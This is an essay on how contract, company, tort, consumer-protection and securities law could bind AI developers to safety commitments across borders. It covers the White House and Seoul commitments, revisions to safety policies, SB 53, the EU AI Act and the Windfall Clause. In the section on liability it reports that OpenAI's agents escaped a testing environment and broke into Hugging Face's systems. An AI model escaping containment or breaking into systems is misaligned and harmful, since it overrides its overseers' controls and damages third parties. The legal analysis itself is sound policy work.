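# Contract law, company law and liability as tools for binding AI developers to safety across borders

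## How contracts, company law and liability can bind an AI developer

Private law governs obligations among people and companies. It includes contracts, the internal rules of companies, trusts, and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Under regulation, officials enforce rules set by the state, while private law mostly leaves it to the holder of a right to ask a court or an arbitrator for money or an order. Merchants and shipowners have long used private law to hold each other to promises across borders. Some lawyers and AI safety researchers now ask whether it could also hold a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to its safety commitments. A safety commitment is a promise, legally binding or not, to test, secure, limit, delay or disclose something for the sake of safety.

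Most of AI developers' safety commitments so far have no legal force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international rules and noted a common complaint among researchers that existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made another voluntary commitment when they signed a one-page accord at the White House. It provides for an independent external auditor of each firm's safety controls, and President Trump called it "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and no rule on who picks the auditors.

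Treaties are slow, though they are the obvious remedy when developers sell their models in dozens of countries. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and 21 parties had signed by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that two years after the opening it had one, from the European Union. Even in force, it would bind states, which would then have to make their own rules for companies.

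A stricter treaty looks further off. In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders called for mandatory independent testing of new models, but Trump told the United Nations that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China did not join the call, though it accepts oversight within the UN. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

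### The argument for private law, and a doubt about it

Hernandez (2025) contributed *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* to a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The piece criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by defining it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Such a rule cannot operate until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernandez wanted the law to use measurable warning signs instead, as nuclear agreements use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

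Clear thresholds do not stop companies' lawyers from looking for loopholes. Hernandez, who has a background in corporate law and has worked at multinational technology companies, warned in the comments that OpenAI and its rivals would tell their in-house counsel to find a way around any signed ban. The post compares this with tax, where multinationals obey the letter of the law and still get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what it was supposed to stop, though that figure is a guess. If the penalty is a fine, a company can treat it as a cost of doing business. But Hernandez also pointed out that lawyers in large firms and legal departments can delay deals, rewrite terms and demand transparency in ways that policymakers often cannot, and proposed drawing on the contract law of multinational deals in future.

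A commenter replied that legal compliance could not be the only tool. The commenter argued that nuclear non-proliferation has held up because states back it with crippling sanctions and sometimes military strikes on enrichment plants, and that a regime enforced like European data-protection law would have failed long ago. The commenter still expected compliance lawyers to play a key role, so the two positions were close. They left open how much a legal text can do when no state is ready to back it with force. Hernandez's warning also applies to contracts, because a developer's lawyers will look for ways around them and will usually have helped to draft them.

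Blycha, Myint and colleagues make a broader argument for private law in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They argue that the current focus on legislation comes from underestimating how much of economic life contracts already govern, including details that no statute covers. They see an important role for legislation but think it cannot meet all the legal needs of AI safety. They also doubt that written rules alone make people obey the law. Drivers who keep to the speed limit have rarely read the traffic regulations, but they have paid fines or seen others pay them. This leads them to develop the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software checks an AI agent's actions against contract terms as the agent acts.

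The point about neglect seems fair, but it applies less well to safety commitments, because AULA chiefly concerns firms whose AI agents deal with one another. Each firm loses money if the other breaks its word, so each has a reason to sue. But a promise to test a dangerous model mainly protects people who are not party to the deal.

### One promise and five questions

Suppose a developer, a Delaware company with customers in Europe and Asia, announces on its website that it will not release its next model before an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. A court would normally treat this as a statement of policy rather than a binding contract, because nobody gave the developer anything in return and the developer can change the page at any time.

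The developer could give the same words legal force through a contract or its company constitution, and a court might give them some force in a negligence suit. How much force depends on whom the promise binds, who can enforce it, what remedy a court or tribunal can give, who can change the terms, and whether the remedy comes before the harm. These five questions apply equally to a clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, a Pentagon contract or a factory-safety accord in the garment industry. Timing matters more for AI than for most commerce, because damages can compensate a buyer for late steel but do little about a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

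### The promise as a contract

The developer needs someone to contract with. Suppose a cloud company that rents out computing power offers the developer a discount in return for its promise. The discount is consideration, the thing each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the American states, generally require consideration before they enforce a promise as a contract. It need not be a fair price. In England one pound off the bill would do, though American courts are more sceptical of a sum that is plainly a pretence. English courts will enforce a promise without consideration if it is in a deed, a document that the promisor executes with extra formality. American courts sometimes enforce one because someone reasonably relied on it. France and Germany have no doctrine of consideration.

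The contract binds only the company that signed it, not its rivals or even its sister companies. A careful cloud company would therefore add a term to stop the developer from moving the model to an affiliate and releasing it there.

Enforcement is harder because of privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract can sue on it. If the developer skips the test and the model then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital has no claim under the contract. The parties can change that by making the hospital a third-party beneficiary, an outsider with a right to enforce the contract. In England, a 1999 statute allows this if the contract identifies the outsider by name, class or description, so "any operator of a hospital" could suffice. American courts let intended beneficiaries sue, but not people who merely happen to benefit. Commercial lawyers routinely add a clause denying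 third parties the right to enforce the contract, and a developer's counsel would surely ask for one.

The ordinary remedy for breach of contract is damages, money that puts the claimant where it would have been had the other side kept its promise. The cloud company's damages may be close to nothing, since an untested model uses its computers just as a tested one does. If releasing two months early is worth $200 million to the developer and a breach costs it $10 million, the developer gains $190 million by breaking its promise. Lawyers call this efficient breach, though it is efficient only if the $10 million covers everyone's losses, and here it leaves out the hospital's. The parties can agree on a larger amount in advance, within limits. English courts refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance, and American courts require a reasonable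 estimate of loss, which is hard to make when the loss is a catastrophe that may never happen.

A better remedy for this purpose is specific performance, a court order to do what was promised instead of paying damages. Common-law courts treat it as exceptional and grant it when money would be inadequate. Careful wording can make a promise easier to enforce. A judge enforcing a promise to "arrange thorough testing" would have to supervise the testing, but a promise *not to release* a model before a named test requires only an injunction, an order to refrain. English courts grant these fairly readily to uphold a clear negative promise. A judge can also grant a temporary injunction within days and hold the release until trial. This can prevent the harm if the cloud company learns of the plan in time and wants to stop a large customer. A right to advance notice of any release would therefore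 be as valuable as the penalty clause.

Since the parties may be in different countries, the contract should also specify the governing law and the forum. The governing law is the legal system whose rules determine what the contract means and whether someone has broken it. The forum is the court or tribunal that hears the dispute, and it may apply another country's law. For example, a tribunal in Singapore can decide under English law whether a Delaware company broke its promise. The parties can choose arbitration, in which a private tribunal makes a binding decision. Companies like arbitration for international deals because it keeps them out of each other's home courts and because awards are easier to enforce abroad than most court judgments. However, proceedings are usually confidential, so the public might never learn that a developer had skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

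The cloud company and the developer can also agree at any time to amend or cancel the contract, which could end the promise. If the hospital has enforceable rights under the contract, English law restricts such changes once the hospital has relied on those rights, unless the contract lets the two firms make them anyway.

### The promise as a rule in the company's constitution

A company's constitution is the founding documents that set out its powers and how it is governed. In Delaware the main one is the certificate of incorporation. A developer incorporated there could add a rule against releasing any model above a stated level of ability before an outside test. The rule would bind the company and its directors, who must act within the certificate. It would also apply when the company operates abroad, because courts generally apply the law of the place of incorporation to a company's internal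 affairs. Subsidiaries have their own constitutions, so the parent would have to use its control over them to extend the rule.

A shareholder can ask a court to stop directors from breaching the certificate, or can sue the directors on the company's behalf, in which case any damages go to the company. Customers, hospitals and foreign governments ordinarily lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. As in contract law, a court can grant an injunction before the release, but the shareholders who could ask for it would also profit from an early launch, so at least one of them has to care about the rule for other reasons.

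The usual way for a company to escape a safety commitment in its charter is to amend the charter. In Delaware, the board proposes the change and, by default, holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Those holders may be just the founders and a few investors. The drafters can make amendment harder by requiring a larger majority or the consent of whoever holds a special share. If that holder is independent and has its own lawyers and a right to information, the commitment would be harder to escape than a contract between two firms that want to keep each other's business. A weaker option that already exists is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This leaves directors much more discretion than a flat ban on untested releases would.

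### The promise as a standard of care

A negligence claim does not require an agreement between the parties. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. A court can use the website promise as evidence of that standard, since it suggests that the developer thought a test sensible and feasible. If most rivals run such tests, the court may also take their practice as a guide. Neither point is conclusive, because a company can break its own policy without being negligent, and a whole industry can be careless.

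In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the test and the delay cost $5 million, and skipping them leaves a one per cent chance of a $2 billion loss, the expected loss is $20 million and a reasonable developer runs the test. (Strictly, P should count only the risk that the test would have removed.) Courts rarely do the sum, and for new models nobody knows P with any confidence. The logic still favours more care as the possible loss grows. Blycha and colleagues apply it to organisations that deploy AI agents, and add that an agent's unpredictability is no excuse: published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could have foreseen the exact course of events. The same reasoning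 ought to reach a developer, which usually knows more about its model than any customer does.

The hospital cannot enforce the contract or the company's constitution, but it can sue under liability law, and the developer cannot remove its legal duty by a vote. However, the hospital has to prove that a test would have caught the fault, and many courts refuse compensation for financial loss that involves no injury or property damage. If the hospital wins, it normally receives money after the harm has happened, limited to what the developer and its insurers can pay. Courts sometimes forbid conduct that threatens imminent harm, but a claimant would need strong evidence about a model it has never seen. Liability also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague public promises, because future claimants can use precise ones as evidence.

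A state can bring claims that would be difficult for a private claimant. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state did not claim negligence. It sued for public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large, and for unfair or deceptive business practices. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, so a company may be liable for misleading statements even when they aren't contractually binding. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the remedies sought include injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties would matter to a company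 of OpenAI's size only if the court counted a great many violations. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its next models, though it would come months after the break-in. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

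## Public safety promises: the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight safety commitments with the Biden White House, the first joint safety promises AI developers had made to a government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and judges voluntary commitments to have the weakest design, even though in practice they govern the most capable systems.

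In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Their other promises were to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, make AI-generated audio and images detectable, publish the abilities and limits of major models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps address problems such as climate change.

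None of this formed a contract, because the companies made their promises to the government and the public, and neither gave any consideration. The text calls the commitments voluntary and says the companies intend them to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a client note from the law firm Jones Day, described them as non-binding. Many claims would fail anyway because the wording is too vague. A judge could hardly decide, for example, whether a company had broken a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

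The next round was more international. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the large American developers, the group included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

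*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, is more exact than the White House list. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

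That last promise is close to the website promise in the previous section's example, and it fails as a contract for the same reasons. The companies also kept control of its content. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The text sets out the companies' "approaches" in eight numbered paragraphs and allows those approaches to evolve as long as the companies publish their reasons. The promise not to deploy is in the fourth paragraph, so on a literal reading it can evolve too. American courts call a promise illusory, and will not enforce it as a contract, when the person who made it stays free to drop it.

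### What companies did about the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

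The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for those that signed in September, although both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something.

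Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average cannot exceed 21 per cent when eleven companies score zero and the other five score two-thirds or less. Some of the eleven mostly do not develop their own models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

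Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored 34 per cent. This is surprising, because such rewards attract reports only if people know about them. Marking AI-generated content scored 92 per cent, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

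The scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the search found no adequate published evidence, so a company may have secured its weights well and still scored zero. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave the point for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got credit for its partnerships on child protection, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nor do the scores show which measures the companies would have taken without any commitment. In an American lawsuit over a binding promise, the claimant could demand the company's internal documents, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

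Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suit each company's business, and allow the public to verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 partly met these recommendations. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company's outside auditor will report to an independent committee of its board. This lets directors check whether the safeguards work, but it does not give the public a way to check.

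### What companies did about the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were easier for outsiders to check because they set a deadline and called for a published safety framework. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had missed some part of the promise. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai). The count depends on what qualifies as a framework, since METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found only twelve developers with a framework in September 2026.

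A company can publish a framework that promises very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as a pause in development, and do not make clear who has the final say. A claimant would struggle to prove a breach of such terms even if they were in a contract.

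### How companies rewrite their own policies

Anthropic once wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its version of a safety framework, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this rule in version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

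Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version added a public safety roadmap and outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's argument has some force, but it is an argument for a binding agreement among several developers, in which each could count on the others to pause. As things stood, Anthropic could make the change without the consent of any government, customer or fellow signatory. It also published its reasons, which is all the Seoul text calls for when a company's approach evolves.

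Other developers have revised their policies too. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed the changes. The accounts omitted 30 per cent of the material changes entirely, and the share omitted or only vaguely mentioned was 64 per cent. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

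Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy made 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not clearly identify 58 of the changes. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for how much AI may accelerate research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

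Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were all Claude models made by Anthropic, so no second person checked the results independently. The rules also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls only from 75 to 70 per cent, so the finding that most changes were weakenings seems fairly secure.

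OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2025, but it has not publicly invoked the clause. No rival gave anything in return for the promise, and the Charter does not let anyone outside OpenAI decide whether a project is safety-conscious or close enough to AGI. A rival that sued to enforce the promise would be relying on an agreement the two companies had not yet made.

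Companies sometimes hold back without any legal duty to do so. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company's progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic is equally free to shorten it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the company's recent voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise, and calls for legislation.

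### Suing because someone relied on a promise

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but argued that it had broken promises on which people relied. American law has a doctrine for broken promises of this kind, promissory estoppel. A court can enforce a promise without consideration if

- the person who made it should reasonably have expected someone to act on it,
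- someone did act on it, and
- injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it.

The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which may mean compensation for the claimant's losses instead of performance of the promise.

An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's pause rule might try such a claim. The engineer would have to show that the company made a clear promise and that it was reasonable to rely on a policy the company kept revising. Even if the claim succeeded, the engineer would probably recover only lost pay, since a court would be very unlikely to halt a model's training to compensate one employee. The hospital in the previous section's example would have no claim, because it never relied on the policy.

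Courts have been reluctant to treat a company's public assurances as promises. In 1993 a Michigan judge used promissory estoppel to stop General Motors from moving car production out of Ypsilanti, a township that had given it tax breaks. The state's appeals court reversed the decision that year because it saw the company's talk of jobs as usual for a business seeking a tax break, not as a promise to stay. Ypsilanti had given up tax revenue, which is more than anyone gave for the Seoul commitments. Claimants in England have a harder task, because promissory estoppel there generally serves only as a defence, not as grounds for suing.

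### Deceptive statements to customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law, including the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices. It can act without a contract or proof that a particular customer relied on a promise. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes how the agency compares what a company tells its users with what its software, internal rules and staff do. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities before release but secretly skipped a test, the FTC could sue. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions.

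A developer that openly changes its policy before skipping the test faces much less legal risk. Its old statement was true when customers read it, and its new one does not promise the test. The FTC therefore has more power over secret breaches than over public retreats such as Anthropic's.

The FTC's remedies are also weaker than they look. In October 2026 it settled with a Florida car dealer accused of advertising prices thousands of dollars below what it charged. National Law Review's *Recent Developments Signal Shift In FTC Enforcement Strategy, Not Enforcement Priorities* (2026) explained that the FTC Act allowed an injunction but not damages, so the dealer paid no penalty. If the dealer violates the settlement order, however, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Other consumer statutes and FTC rules allow larger sums, and some digital businesses have paid $100 million or more,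 but those cases mostly concern things such as fees and subscriptions.

In a deception case over a safety promise, the FTC's order would matter more than the money. A developer that settled could be legally required to carry out its tests and report on them to the FTC, and it could not cancel that duty by editing its website. But only the FTC can bring a case under the FTC Act, and its priorities change with its leadership. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order too great a burden on innovation. State attorneys general can use similar state laws without waiting for the FTC, as California did when it sued OpenAI. That case should show whether a court considers general statements about safety specific enough to deceive anyone.

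### Statements in a share prospectus

In the United States, a developer that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. In its amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

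The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and underwriters can be liable too, but can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care. A federal law that protects many corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

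Anthropic's statement about future models is partly an opinion, and opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. In 2015, in a case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can still be misleading if the company does not believe it or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. An investor could use this rule if, for example, Anthropic had withheld internal evidence that contradicted its assessment.

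The investor would recover money for the fall in the share price, but the court would not order the company to follow its safety policy. If skipping a test raised the share price, investors would have no loss to claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, can also seek penalties and injunctions, but it too is concerned with whether investors were told the truth. A company can reduce its legal risk by stating in the prospectus that it may change its safety policy at any time, and its lawyers will almost certainly advise it to do so. Securities law therefore discourages companies from hiding a broken safety commitment but does little to stop them from abandoning one openly.

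### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that give developers' safety frameworks legal effect. These laws are regulation rather than private law, but they partly rely on promises that the companies write themselves.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
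| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A hospital or a rival developer cannot sue over a breach, but employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting certain dangers. This protection may help the attorney general learn of a breach.

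SB 53 thus supplies the legal force that the Seoul commitments lacked, but within narrow limits. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The fine is also small. In the previous section's example, an early release was worth $200 million to the developer, so a single $1 million fine would not change its decision.

The developer can also change the framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and a justification. It does not need the state's approval, so it could weaken a rule and then release a model that the old rule would have blocked. The duty to explain has not obviously made revisions clearer. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of material changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in five revisions after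 it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California ordinarily allows 15 days. Like California's law, it does not give injured people a right to sue.

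The European rules are harder to escape by rewriting a policy. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must send the AI Office each update to their framework within five business days and explain how and why it changed. But the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, whether or not they sign the Code. A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework must still satisfy the Commission that its model meets the Act.

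The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that put their models on the European market. The maximum fine for a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover would be €900 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which could cost the developer more than the fine. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but they cannot make the Commission act on the complaint.

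## The Windfall Clause: a profit-sharing contract tested under English and Delaware law

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI developer would promise, years in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that OpenAI helped to fund. The promise concerns money rather than safety, but unlike the Seoul commitments it would be legally binding. Both its supporters and its critics have closely examined how a developer might get out of it.

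The other party to the contract is a distributor, such as a charity or trust, which receives the money and spends it for the common good. What the developer owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The report offers this scale as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band given away |
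|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

The bands work like those of an income tax. In the report's example, a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

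The 1 per cent band gets the developer used to paying, and the early payments would be evidence that it considered itself bound. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. In 2025 its pre-tax profit of roughly $133 billion was slightly above the 0.1 per cent threshold, so it would have owed less than $200 million.

### Why a developer might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause could win a developer public goodwill, help it recruit and make governments less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages. The developer would start to benefit at once and might never have to make the large payments.

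*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost for a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, it values the commitment at about $650 million. The biggest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $414 million that year in the same dollars. The paper's formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The standard method, dividing by 1.1, raises the figure to about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a commitment with no end date.

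The cost is low only because the windfall is unlikely and far in the future. For a developer with a 10 per cent chance of owing the same sums, starting ten years after signing, the standard method puts the cost at about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, so they call the project time-sensitive.

There may also be a safety benefit. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to an existing mathematical model of a race to build very powerful AI. Each firm in the model chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. More safety means slower progress. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses

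s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second firm, and e measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Firms therefore cut safety when the race is close or when they hate to lose.

The clause makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers may also value. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad they consider the donation on the same scale, the clause multiplies e by

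(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5 (numbers invented for illustration), the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4 without the clause. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes with a d of 0.2, e falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner then values the prize at 90 per cent of its previous worth but is much more likely to survive to collect it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65.

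Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from the clause when the race is more dangerous, for instance because more firms are competing. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe even without the clause can only lose by signing. They assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner then pays.

They also find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, and conclude that the pledge is credible. I would limit that conclusion to the race itself.

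Once a firm has won the race safely, it has already benefited from the race being calmer and would be richer if it kept the money, so only an enforceable contract would make it pay.

### The case under Delaware law

A shareholder might object that directors have no right to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts generally defer to directors who act in good faith, with reasonable care and without a conflict of interest. The courts also require corporate gifts to be reasonable in size, and as a guide they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, which is 10 per cent of taxable income.

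Payments under the clause could exceed that guide. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion. The grant looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues also found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

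The argument is sound for a cheap, speculative promise, but it weakens as the expected cost rises. Directors who foresaw a $207 billion cost would need to show much larger benefits than goodwill and easier recruitment. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more discretion.

Signing early also makes the clause harder to challenge later. Shareholders would normally have three years from signing to sue, by analogy with Delaware's limitation period, and later payments would not restart that period. A court would also hesitate to take contractual rights away from a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

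The distributor can supply consideration by publicising the developer's gift or setting up charitable programmes. Even without consideration, a charity can enforce a promise more easily under American law than could the employee in the previous section who relied on Anthropic's pause rule. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to donate to charity is binding without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York still require some reliance.

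### How a developer could escape

A developer might try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a subsidiary, but the contract can bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but company law restricts dividends to what is left after accounting for debts. Selling the technology to a company that has not signed the clause is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would get its share, and that directors would have no good reason to sell the technology for less than it was worth.

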